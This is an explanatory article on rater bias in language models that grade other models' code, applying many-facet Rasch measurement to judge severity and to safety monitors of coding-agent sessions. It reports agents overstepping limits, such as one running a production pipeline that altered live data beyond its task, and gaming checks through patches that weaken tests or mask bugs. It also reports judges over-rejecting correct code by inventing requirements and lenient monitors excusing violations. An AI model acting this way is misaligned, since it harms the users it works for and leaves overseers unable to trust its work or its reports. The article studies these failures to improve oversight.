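# Modeling rater bias when language models grade code written by other models

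## Language models as graders of code

Rater bias is a systematic tendency in how a person or program gives scores. Researchers have long studied it in people who mark essays, speaking tests and clinical examinations, and have built statistical models to measure it. The same problem now arises in software, where language models write a large share of new code and other language models grade much of it.

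The code's writer is usually a coding agent, a language model that writes and changes code over many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. It produces a patch, which is a proposed change to a code base. On GitHub, a site for hosting code, a patch arrives as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review before merging. A judge is a language model that scores or accepts another model's work. Rater is the broader term for any person or model that gives scores.

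Agents drafted more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to the company's annual figures, reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). GitHub treats its count as a minimum because it can only include the agents it detects. Data on the share of code written by AI, rather than the share of pull requests, are less complete. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, but EconoTimes points out in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) that nobody has measured the share across the industry. The median pull request also grew from 44 to 72 lines in the year to June 2026 at a group of companies studied by DX, an analytics vendor, in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*.

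Language models also review code. *GitHub Copilot Code Review Hits 60M Reviews* (Jengar, 2026) reports that Copilot handled more than one in five code reviews on GitHub by March 2026. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so its results should be read with some caution. In addition, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so in many firms both a model and a person read the patch. The person may not read it closely, since 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail.

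### What judges are for

When a coding agent attempts a problem many times, a judge can pick which attempt to keep. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had two models write 16 patches for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues in which hidden tests decide whether a patch works. For the stronger model, a patch picked at random solved the problem 39.6% of the time. Picking with a judge and a list of criteria raised that to 54.2%. A perfect picker would have reached 65.6%, so the judge achieved a little over half of the possible gain.

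Judges also decide what happens to individual patches. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes pipelines in which a judge can accept a patch for merging or pass it to a human reviewer. Harjot Gill, who runs the review company CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of the firm's low-risk changes ship without human review, while changes to payment logic, authorization rules or database schemas should go to an engineer who owns that area. An overly strict judge sends sound patches to human reviewers unnecessarily, while a lenient one accepts bad patches that nobody will check afterward.

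A judge overseeing an agent may have to grade a whole session. It reads the agent's commands and their results and flags harmful actions, such as deleting data or switching off a safeguard, that may leave no trace in the final patch. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave judges full sessions of customer-service agents, including every tool call and the policy the agents had to follow. Those judges ruled on whether the agent had succeeded, which is easier to check afterwards than whether it did harm along the way.

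A judge's scores can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model toward whatever earns a high reward. If the judge is biased, the model learns to produce what the judge overrates. Li cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues showing that under prolonged optimization against a fixed reward model, the measured reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

### What tests leave open

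Code can be graded by running tests instead of relying on judgment, but incorrect code can pass the tests. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, collect results for three earlier repair systems on a standard set of Java bugs. Between 51.5% and 62.5% of the patches that passed the tests were correct.

Newer agents show a similar gap. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review patches that SWE-bench's automatic grader had passed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches and would not have merged about half of those that passed, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers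 may reject a patch for house style as well as for a real fault, so this result is not directly comparable to the wrong patches in the Java results.

Some of the trouble comes from weak tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers performance fixes that coding agents wrote and projects merged. In most of them, the added tests also pass on the unfixed code. Other patches pass a sound check by removing the symptom while leaving the bug in place. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) gives examples from Linux kernel crashes, where the patch returns early from a function to avoid the crash, or silently replaces a bad value with a valid one instead of reporting an error.

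Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some of the original benchmark's tests were so specific that they could reject correct fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change. Another sound solution to the same issue may therefore fail them.

A patch can pass every test and still rewrite files unnecessarily, leave an untested security hole, or be too tangled for the next developer to maintain. Few test suites check for such faults, so someone has to judge them, and it is uncertain how well a model does so. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored low with their judge, GPT-5, and had the same model sort the judge's objections at a higher reasoning setting. It classed 54% as useful, mostly because they identified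 a missed root cause or edge case, and the other 46% as redundant, overly specific or otherwise misplaced.

Essay graders are evaluated mainly by comparing them with other graders, but code graders can also be checked against facts that don't depend on any rater's opinion. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a judge accepted four of the five merged files that failed an automatic check of their syntax and structure. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the four acceptances were certainly errors, and finding them didn't require a panel of experts.

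Execution can also check the tests. In the benchmark from *SWE Atlas* (2026), agents write tests that must pass on working code and fail on a copy with the relevant code emptied out. A judge separately checks whether the tests cover the gaps they were meant to fill, which running the program cannot establish.

### The forms of score

The simplest score is accept or reject. Li's patch judges return "resolved" or "not resolved" and a probability. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), the judge decides whether the patch fixes the known bug and whether the repair is valid rather than a workaround for the faulty logic. A patch that changes only harmless decoys fails the first criterion even if the program's measured performance recovers.

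A numerical scale, say from 1 to 10, records degrees of quality. It also leaves each judge to decide what a 6 means.

A rubric divides the decision into separate criteria. The one that Raghavendra and colleagues use has four groups of them: whether the edits are minimal and sufficient, whether the patch meets the request, whether it avoids cheating such as weakening tests, and whether it should run as intended. The judge marks each criterion *i* with a score *s* of 0 or 1, and each carries a weight *w* of 1, 2 or 3. The total is

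S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A patch that meets one criterion of weight 3 and one of weight 1, but misses one of weight 2, scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Rubrics can be long. For example, *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) uses 18 judges, each of which counts the problems it finds in a different dimension of code quality.

In the last common form, which Zhao and colleagues study, the judge chooses between two patches. This avoids the need to interpret a score such as 6, because a judge that is equally harsh on both patches still picks the same one. However, the winner may be only the better of two bad patches.

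The scoring format limits which biases can appear in the data. A judge can overuse middle scores only on a scale that has them, and its score on one criterion can influence its score on another only if it scores at least two. When a judge can only accept or reject code, its strictness lies in its threshold for acceptance, which the data don't show directly.

### Random error and three systematic effects

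Suppose a patch deserves a 7. A judge that scores it four times and gives 6, 8, 7 and 7 makes random errors, which are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging reduces them. A judge that gives 5, 4, 6 and 5 also makes random errors, but its scores center on 5. The two-point difference is systematic bias, and averaging more scores from the same judge would not remove it.

Work on such biases in examiners goes back at least to 1890, when the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote on the element of chance in competitive examinations. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) defines the main ones. Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than others would for the same work, and its opposite is leniency. Eckes reports that specialists generally consider severity the most pervasive and damaging effect. Central tendency is overuse of the middle of the scale. Halo is a rater's tendency to let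 one impression shape the scores on separate criteria. Eckes calls this "illusory" halo. The qualifier is useful because correct code is often readable too, so similar scores on the two criteria may be accurate. A fourth effect, differential rater functioning, is severity that changes with the kind of work or with its author.

In the invented example below, three judges score the same four patches from 1 to 10. Each cell gives correctness first and readability second.

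| Patch | Trusted scores | Judge A: severity | Judge B: central tendency | Judge C: halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 / 4 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 5 | 5 / 4 |
| 2 | 7 / 8 | 5 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 8 / 8 |
| 3 | 4 / 9 | 2 / 7 | 5 / 7 | 8 / 9 |
| 4 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 3 |

Judge A takes two points off every score. Judge B keeps every score between 5 and 7, which shrinks the gap between the best and worst patches' correctness scores from six points to two. Judge C scores readability accurately but also lets it affect the correctness score, so patch 3, which is tidy but wrong, gets an 8 for correctness.

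### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge's mistakes are measured against a reference outcome, such as test results or an expert's verdict, which determines whether each patch passes or fails. The false acceptance rate is the share of failing patches that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of passing patches that it rejects. The title question of *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) concerns false rejections.

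Suppose patches 1 and 2 in the table pass their tests, patches 3 and 4 fail, and a judge accepts any patch it scores at least 6 for correctness. Judge A rejects patch 2, a false rejection rate of one in two, and accepts neither failing patch. Judge C rejects patch 1 and accepts patch 3, so its false rejection and false acceptance rates are both one in two. Judge B makes no mistakes, but only because the threshold happens to fall between its scores for the passing and failing patches. With a threshold of 5 it accepts all four patches, and with a threshold of 8 it accepts none.

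In Shi and colleagues, a judge using a rubric that human developers had corrected accepted 94% of the valid patches in cases where three human raters had all agreed, a false rejection rate of 6%. One in five of the patches it accepted was invalid. This proportion is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate, which is the share of invalid patches that the judge accepts. It also depends on how many invalid patches the agent submits.

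A reference outcome can itself be wrong. Li treats test results as a reference standard, not as ground truth, because tests can be too weak or too strict. Expert judgments are no more reliable. Shi and colleagues measured agreement among three Google developers who each used their own rubric to sort 52 test-passing patches into valid and invalid. Agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three new raters who shared carefully written rubrics reached 0.66. Some of a judge's apparent false acceptances will therefore be errors in the reference outcome.

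### Why a correlation cannot reveal severity

Studies of judges often report the correlation between two sets of scores, which doesn't measure a constant difference in severity. If one judge gives four patches 9, 7, 6 and 4, and another gives them 7, 5, 4 and 2, the second judge is two points harsher on every patch, yet the correlation is exactly 1. Calculating it involves subtracting each judge's own average, here 6.5 and 4.5, which leaves 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5 for both judges and removes the difference in severity. A rank correlation also misses the difference, because taking two points off every score doesn't change the order of the patches.

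This does no harm if the task is to pick the best of the four patches, because both judges pick the same one. If the task is to accept or reject each patch with a threshold of 6, the first judge accepts three and the second accepts one.

Other common statistics do not fill the gap. The share of patches on which the two judges give exactly the same score is zero, but the correlation between their scores is 1. This illustrates Eckes's complaint that different coefficients can lead to contradictory conclusions from the same data. Eckes adds that raters can be highly consistent but inaccurate, and that these coefficients describe a group of raters without showing how any one of them scores.

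If both judges scored the same patches, comparing their averages reveals the two-point difference, but telling whether one judge is severe or the other lenient requires trusted scores. When the judges graded different patches, a lower average may come from a stricter judge or from worse code. The many-facet Rasch model tries to separate these two explanations by estimating code quality and judge severity together.

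## How the many-facet Rasch model separates the grader from the code

The many-facet model extends one that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for tests with right and wrong answers. Each person has an ability B, each question has a difficulty D, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

log(P / (1 − P)) = B − D

Here P is the probability of a right answer, P / (1 − P) is the odds, and the logarithm is natural. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits. When they are equal, the odds are even and P is 50%. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so a person whose ability is one logit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 88% at two logits and 95% at three.

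The same formula can describe a judge that accepts or rejects patches. The patch's quality replaces ability, and the judge's severity replaces difficulty. If a patch's quality is one logit above the judge's severity, the judge has a 73% chance of accepting it.

### Adding criteria, raters and a scale

Many judges give scores instead of verdicts, and give them on several criteria. John Michael Linacre extended the model to such ratings in 1989, and explains it in Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*. For code, the formula becomes

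log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the judge gives the score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below it. The terms on the right are all in logits:

- θ is the quality of the patch.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. Few patches handle every edge case and most of them run, so "handles every edge case" has a higher δ than "runs without an error".
- α is the severity of the judge.
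- τₖ is the threshold between the scores k − 1 and k. When θ − δ − α equals τₖ, the two scores are equally likely.

The three facets are patches, criteria and judges. An analyst who suspects that the programming language also matters can subtract a fourth term for it. Benjamin Wright, a leading advocate of Rasch's approach, said that such a formula could have twenty terms, as long as only plus and minus signs join them (Wright (1992), in *IRT in the 1990s*).

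The formula stays the same when the raters are language models. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fitted it to the ratings nine models gave social media comments for hate speech. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to the scores from 1 to 5 that 17 models gave news summaries.

The meaning of severity depends on what a high score stands for. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, a high score means a more hateful comment, so a "severe" rater rarely calls a comment hateful. Likewise, if a judge scored an agent's session for harm, high severity would mean that the judge rarely reports harm.

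### One patch, two judges

Take a scale from 1 to 5 with thresholds at −2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2, and a criterion of difficulty 0. Two judges score a patch of quality 1. One has severity 0 and the other has severity 1. For each step up the scale, the formula gives the logarithm of the odds of the higher score over the lower:

| Step | Threshold | Judge of severity 0 | Judge of severity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
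| 1 to 2 | −2 | 1 − 0 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 1 + 2 = 2 |
| 2 to 3 | −0.7 | 1 − 0 + 0.7 = 1.7 | 1 − 1 + 0.7 = 0.7 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.7 | 1 − 0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1 − 1 − 0.7 = −0.7 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 | 1 − 0 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 1 − 2 = −2 |

To turn these into probabilities, we give the score 1 a weight of 1 and multiply by the odds at each step. For the judge of severity 0, the score 2 gets a weight of e³, or 20.1. The score 3 gets 20.1 × e^1.7, or 109.9, the score 4 gets 148.4 and the score 5 gets 54.6. Dividing each weight by their total, 334, gives the probability of that score. The stricter judge's weights are 1, 7.4, 14.9, 7.4 and 1.

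| Judge | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | 0.3% | 6.0% | 32.9% | 44.4% | 16.3% | 3.7 |
| Severity 1 | 3.2% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 23.3% | 3.2% | 3.0 |

The expected score is the average of the five scores, each weighted by its probability. One additional logit of severity lowers this patch's expected score by about 0.7 points. If a project merges patches that score 4 or more, the patch has a 61% chance of being merged with the more lenient judge and a 26% chance with the more severe one.

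The difference in points between the two judges varies from patch to patch. A patch of quality 3 has an expected score of 4.7 from the first judge and 4.3 from the second, a gap of only 0.4, because the scale stops at 5. In the earlier invented example, Judge A took two points off every score. The Rasch model cannot produce that pattern across the whole scale because it treats severity as a constant number of logits.

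### Working back to a fair score

The same calculation also runs backwards. For this scale, the expected score depends only on quality minus severity:

| Quality minus severity | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

Suppose the judge of severity 1 scores a patch several times and the average is 3.0. The table matches 3.0 to a difference of 0, so the patch's quality is 0 + 1 = 1. Its fair score is 3.7, the score it would be likely to get from a judge of average severity, which is 0. An average of 3.7 from the stricter judge would give a fair score of 4.3.

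Eckes's chapter *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), published by the Council of Europe, analyzes scores from a test of German as a foreign language. Eighteen trained raters scored 307 essays on three criteria, using a scale from 2 to 5, and at least two raters scored each essay. Rater 14's scores averaged 3.45 and rater 10's averaged 3.48, so the two look equally strict. After adjusting for the essays each rater received, the model put their averages at 3.15 and 3.94. Rater 14 was much stricter than rater 10 but had graded better essays.

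The adjustment can change an examinee's level. One examinee, whose essay was graded by the two strictest raters in the group, had a raw average of 4.33, which rounded to level 4, but a fair score of 4.84, which rounded to level 5. Those two raters agreed with each other more often than most pairs did, so checking their agreement would not have revealed a problem. Across all 307 examinees, fair scores correlated at 0.96 with the raw averages, yet 53 examinees changed level, 41 of them downward.

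Fair scores depend on which judges define average severity. If every judge on a panel is too lenient, a judge of average severity is too, and the fair scores are too high.

### Judges need patches in common

Suppose judge A grades only agent X's patches, and judge B grades only agent Y's. A's scores average 3.7 and B's average 3.0. For simplicity, let all of an agent's patches have the same quality. Two explanations fit equally well:

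| | Judge B is strict | Agent Y is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of X's patches | 1 | 1 |
| Severity of judge A | 0 | 0 |
| Quality of Y's patches | 1 | 0 |
| Severity of judge B | 1 | 0 |
| Expected scores, X and Y | 3.7 and 3.0 | 3.7 and 3.0 |

Infinitely many other values for the quality of Y's patches and B's severity fit the scores equally well, because the formula uses only the difference between the two, and adding the same number to both leaves that difference unchanged. Collecting more scores from the same arrangement would not help. This arrangement could easily arise in practice, for instance if two teams each run their own agent with their own judge.

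The remedy is overlap between the judges, such as having judge B also grade some of X's patches. If B's scores for them average 3.0 where A's averaged 3.7, B is one logit stricter and the two agents are equally good. If B's scores also average 3.7, the judges are equally strict and Y's patches are worse.

Both judges need to grade some of the same patches, not just some work by both agents, because each patch has its own quality in the model. Without this overlap, the analyst has to assume that both judges received equally good patches, which is reasonable only if the patches were assigned at random.

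The model can compare graders A and C even if they scored no patches in common, as long as each shares patches with grader B. In the German data, raters 1 and 3 are connected through raters 14, 8 and 12. One rater rescored two essays from each of the other seventeen. Without that rater, the seventeen would have formed three unconnected groups, and the model could not have compared severity between them.

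A linked design can need few ratings. One example in the Council of Europe chapter has four raters and ten examinees. The first nine examinees each get one rater, and the tenth gets all four. This connects everyone with 13 ratings per task, compared with 40 if every rater scored every examinee. However, the comparison between raters is imprecise because it depends entirely on one examinee.

Human graders usually don't have time to score every piece of work, but with language models it is often affordable to have every judge score everything. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) planned for 12 models to score 2,377 essays at least three times each. One model became unavailable partway through and scored only the Portuguese essays, but the other 11 scored every essay.

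### A zero point and enough scores

Even in a fully linked design, adding one logit to every patch's quality and to every judge's severity leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to choose where zero lies. Eckes set the average severity of the raters, the average difficulty of the criteria, and the sum of the thresholds to 0, and left the examinees' measures unconstrained. A rater with a severity of 0 is then as severe as the average rater in that group.

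Sunkavalli instead used pooled human scores to set the zero point on the severity scale. Moving it to the judges' average did not change the order of the judges or the distance between the strictest and the most lenient. Only claims that a judge is stricter than the human standard depend on where the zero is set.

The estimates become more precise with more scores. In the worked example, a single score of 3 from a judge of known severity leaves a standard error of about 1.2 logits on the patch's quality, more than the difference in severity between the two judges. Sixteen such scores would reduce the error to 0.3, if they were independent. For the German raters, the standard error of severity was 0.30 logits for a rater with 60 ratings and 0.15 for one with 204.

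Linacre's rule of thumb, which Eckes cites, is at least 30 scores for each element, such as a rater or a criterion, and at least 10 in each category of the scale. The second requirement is harder to meet as the model becomes more detailed. With 12 judges and 4 criteria on a five-point scale, the basic model has 17 free parameters, not counting those for patch quality. Giving each judge its own thresholds on each criterion raises that to 158, and each of the 48 combinations of judge and criterion would then need at least 10 scores in every category. A judge that almost never gives a 1 may not meet that requirement no matter how many patches it grades.

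If every judge gives a patch 5 on every criterion, the model can't estimate a finite quality for it, because the expected score approaches 5 as quality rises but never reaches it. Nine of the German examinees received the top score on everything, and nine received the bottom score. Similarly, a judge that accepts every patch has no finite severity estimate.

### How a program finds the estimates

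A program such as Linacre's Facets starts from rough guesses for every quality, difficulty, severity and threshold. It uses them to compute the expected total score for each patch, criterion and judge, then compares it with the actual total. If a judge's scores add up to less than expected, the program raises that judge's severity. It similarly adjusts the values for patches, criteria and thresholds, and repeats the process until the expected totals match the actual ones.

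These estimates depend only on the total scores, and the threshold estimates depend on the counts of each score. Two judges who grade the same two patches on one criterion get the same severity if one gives 5 and 1 and the other gives 3 and 3. Psychometricians call the total a sufficient statistic because it contains all the information in the data about the parameter being estimated. The difference between the judges' scoring patterns appears later, in the checks of fit.

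Missing scores need no special treatment because the program uses only the scores that exist. To check the software, Sunkavalli estimated severity with two independent programs, which ranked the judges identically.

### Residuals, infit and outfit

After fitting the model, the analyst can compare each score with its expected score. The difference is the residual. A residual of one point means more for some patches than for others, because some scores naturally vary more. The standardized residual takes this into account:

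z = (x − e) / √w

Here x is the actual score, e is the expected score, and w is the variance the model predicts for the actual score. In the worked example, the judge of severity 1 has an expected score of 3.0 for the patch, with a variance of 0.72. If that judge gives the patch a 5, z is 2 / √0.72, or about 2.4. Analysts usually treat z values above 2 or below −2 as unexpected. If the model holds, about 5% of scores should fall outside that range, and 5.1% did in the German data.

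Two averages summarize a judge's residuals. Outfit is the plain average of z² over all of the judge's scores. Infit weights each z² by its variance:

infit = Σ wz² / Σ w

Infit and outfit both have an expected value of 1, but outfit is more sensitive to a few highly unexpected scores, and infit to many smaller deviations. Suppose a judge gives ten scores. Nine are for patches whose quality equals the judge's severity, and their z² averages 1. The tenth is for an excellent patch, three logits higher. Its expected score is 4.7 with a variance of only 0.27, but the judge gives it a 2, so z² is about 26. The judge's outfit rises to 3.5 and its infit to 2.0.

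Linacre regards fit values from 0.5 to 1.5 as useful, while some researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3. A value well above 1 means the rater's scores are more erratic than the model predicts. A value well below 1 means they are too predictable, which can be a sign of central tendency, halo, or raters copying each other. A judge with good fit can still be wrong, because one that is consistently two logits too lenient can have an infit of exactly 1.

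A model can also fit well overall but fit one part of the data poorly. Cong and colleagues found that the standardized residuals for their 17 language models had an average near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, as the Rasch model predicts. But the larger residuals were concentrated in one criterion, consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source article. Cong and colleagues called a summary "hard" on a criterion if the judges' scores missed their expected values by more than the overall median. On consistency, 75% of the summaries were hard, compared with 35% on coherence. Large residuals may come from disagreement between the judges or from something missing from the model, and the residuals alone don't show which.

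### What the model assumes

The model assumes that a patch has a single quality and that every criterion reflects it. Code can violate this assumption because a patch may be correct and easy to read but insecure. A single θ then combines several qualities, and the rubric determines how much each one counts. If three criteria about style are added, the tidiest patch may rank as the best.

Some criteria are also harder to judge than others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the verdicts of three language models with the majority label from three people on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The models agreed well with people on whether the agent had respected rules about reading files, leaving its environment intact and not exhausting resources. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log.

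The model also assumes that effects are additive, so a judge is equally severe on every patch and criterion. A judge violates this assumption if it is stricter on Python than on Rust, or if it favors patches from its own model family. An analyst can test for such patterns by adding an interaction term, which lets a judge's severity vary by criterion or kind of work.

Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each pairing of their nine models with the ten questions in the hate-speech survey, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. When they let severity vary with the group that a comment targeted, 82 of 126 terms were significant. Human raters also break the assumption of constant severity. Among the German raters, 10 of the 54 pairings of rater and criterion departed from it substantially. These results show that a single severity figure can miss a good deal of the variation in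 how severely a rater grades. They don't show whether models or people are worse, because the studies used different tests and very different amounts of data.

The last assumption is that errors are independent. Once the model has accounted for quality, difficulty and severity, one judge's error on a patch should not help predict another's. Language models are likely to break this assumption because they share training data, model families and post-training methods, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out. The prompt can also cause shared errors, since judges of code respond to superficial cues in it, according to Zhao and colleagues.

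*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-model panel on a text-labeling task was worth only about 2.2 independent judges, because the models' errors were closely correlated. If the errors of nine code judges were similarly correlated, treating their scores as independent would make the standard error for a patch's quality about half as large as it should be.

Fit statistics may not detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge overlooks the same security hole and overrates the patch by one logit, the patch's estimated quality rises by one logit. The residuals stay small because the scores match the inflated estimate. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a test that exploits the hole.

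### When the data do not fit

Psychometricians disagree about what to do when the scores do not fit the model. Those who follow Rasch treat the model as a definition of measurement and look for the fault in the data. Wright summed up this position as "data must fit, else get better data". Those who work in the wider tradition of item response theory add parameters to the model until it fits the data.

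Much of the argument concerns discrimination, which is how sharply a criterion separates good work from bad. Rasch's model treats it as equal for every criterion. The usual alternative multiplies the difference by a discrimination parameter a:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − δ)

Suppose a judge marks patches as pass or fail on two criteria. Correctness has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5, and readability has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Correctness is harder than readability for a patch of quality 0, which has a 27% chance of passing on correctness and a 50% chance on readability. It is easier than readability for a patch of quality 2, which has chances of 95% and 88%.

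Wright found estimating discrimination unacceptable, comparing it to a ruler that changes with the child it measures. The Rasch model requires that comparisons between people not depend on which questions they answered, and Andrich (1998) similarly argued that estimating discrimination destroys this invariance. On this view, unequal discrimination is a sign that the criterion may be biased or may measure something other than the intended quality.

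Ronald Hambleton argued against Wright in a public debate in 1992. In *Hambleton's 9 Theses*, he argued that scientists fit models to data, not the reverse, and that 80 years of building tests had shown that discrimination always varies between questions. He also argued that removing questions that do not fit the model may discard some of the best ones and change what the test covers. Wright's side replied that the Rasch model does not require test makers to discard anything. It helps them find faults, such as a wrong answer key, and they decide what to do.

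A good fit does not prove that the Rasch model is the right choice either. *Rasch still does not fit* cites Goldstein's 1980 demonstration that another one-dimensional model fitted the same data just as well but gave very different estimates of individual ability. The choice of model can therefore affect which patches pass, even when fit statistics cannot distinguish between the models. In *Controversy and the Rasch model*, Andrich suggests that the two sides of the Rasch debate hold incompatible paradigms in Thomas Kuhn's sense, each legitimate on its own terms, in which case more data are unlikely to end the dispute.

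Researchers have applied both approaches to language models. Sachdeva and Boudol take the Rasch position and treat poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the concept itself. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a graded response model, which includes a discrimination parameter. It treats versions of a prompt, such as the original, one with a typo and a paraphrase, as if they were questions on a test, and estimates how sharply the judge separates good from bad work under each. With discrimination in the model, multiplying all the qualities and thresholds by a positive constant and dividing the discriminations by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a unit for the scale as well as a zero.

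The Rasch advice to revise the instrument rather than add parameters to the statistical model is unusually practical for grading code with a language model, provided the fault lies in the rubric or the prompt. A team can reword a vague criterion, merge two scores that the judge does not distinguish, and have every patch regraded the same day, which is rarely possible with human examiners. If rewording does not change the judge's behavior, an added parameter describes it better.

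Neither approach justifies dropping a patch because its scores look strange. Linacre, writing for Winsteps, says that data points that don't fit the model distort the measurement of the underlying quality but may also reveal something important. A patch that gets 5 from three judges and 1 from a fourth may contain a fault that only the fourth noticed, so someone should read it before the analyst decides that judge was wrong.

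## Severity: stricter and more lenient judges

Judges of coding agents differ in severity enough to determine whether a person ever reviews a harmful session. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compares 16 models as judges. Apollo took real coding sessions and had a language model insert failures, such as an exposed password, an unauthorized deletion or an ignored instruction. The judges read the 2,904 resulting sessions and scored the harm from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). They knew which kind of failure to grade, but not what the editing model had inserted or where.

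On this scale a strict judge gives high scores, whereas in the Rasch formula greater severity lowers scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to be strict, and the Claude models tended to be lenient.

Apollo describes two sessions in detail. In the first, a user asked only for a bug fix and some tests, but the agent also ran the full production pipeline, which changed live data in ways that are hard to reverse. In the second, the agent saved a website token in a configuration file, correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design.

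| Judge | Production run (reference score 8) | Website token (reference score 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose a company sends every session that scores 7 or more to a human reviewer. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the reviewer sees neither session, and with GPT-5.5 the reviewer sees both. These two judges differ by five points on each session, as they would if one were simply stricter. Gemini 2.5 Pro is among the strictest judges of the first session and the most lenient of the second, so strictness alone doesn't explain its scores. It also comes closest to the reference scores overall.

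A low score can mean that the judge missed the failure or noticed it and excused it. Sonnet 4.6 recognized that the production run was a violation, but treated it as trivial because the fix was correct and the pipeline finished without errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, mostly failed to flag violations. Both judges would count as lenient in a severity estimate, though a clearer rubric is more likely to help Sonnet 4.6.

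The reference scores come from a pipeline of several models that were told which failure had been put into each session. Apollo adjusted the pipeline until it matched its staff's judgment in 99 of 100 cases, but a judge can still score well by sharing the pipeline's biases, so it is uncertain whether a given judge is too lenient. The gap between two judges doesn't depend on the reference, because they scored the same sessions.

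### Rejecting correct code

A judge that checks code against a written requirement can also be too strict and reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* calls this overcorrection. The study covers more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks, each with one correct and one buggy program. Five models read the requirement and a program, without running anything, and said whether the program met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a fix whenever the answer was no.

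The results below are for MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks. "Short" is the yes-or-no prompt and "long" is the one that asks for a fix.

| Judge | False rejection, short | False rejection, long | False acceptance, short | False acceptance, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.7% | near 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 39.6% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
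| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 74.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 88.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% |

The long prompt made every judge reject more correct programs and accept fewer buggy ones, as they would if they had become more severe. GPT-4o changed the most. It wrongly rejected 451 programs, up from 184, and rejected nearly all of the 19 buggy programs it had previously accepted. If all the correct programs were equally good, this change would amount to about 2.6 logits of added severity.

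When asked for an explanation without a fix, GPT-4o and Llama became much stricter, while Mistral rejected fewer correct programs on all three benchmarks. The models gave their verdict before the explanation, so writing out their reasons can't have changed it. The wording may have influenced them instead, since the long prompt discusses explanations and fixes only for when the answer is no.

These judges rejected correct programs by mistake, not because they applied a higher standard. In 48% of 4,190 explanations for false rejections, the judge claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. In another 14% the judge invented a requirement, in 13% it claimed a mistake at a boundary value, and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

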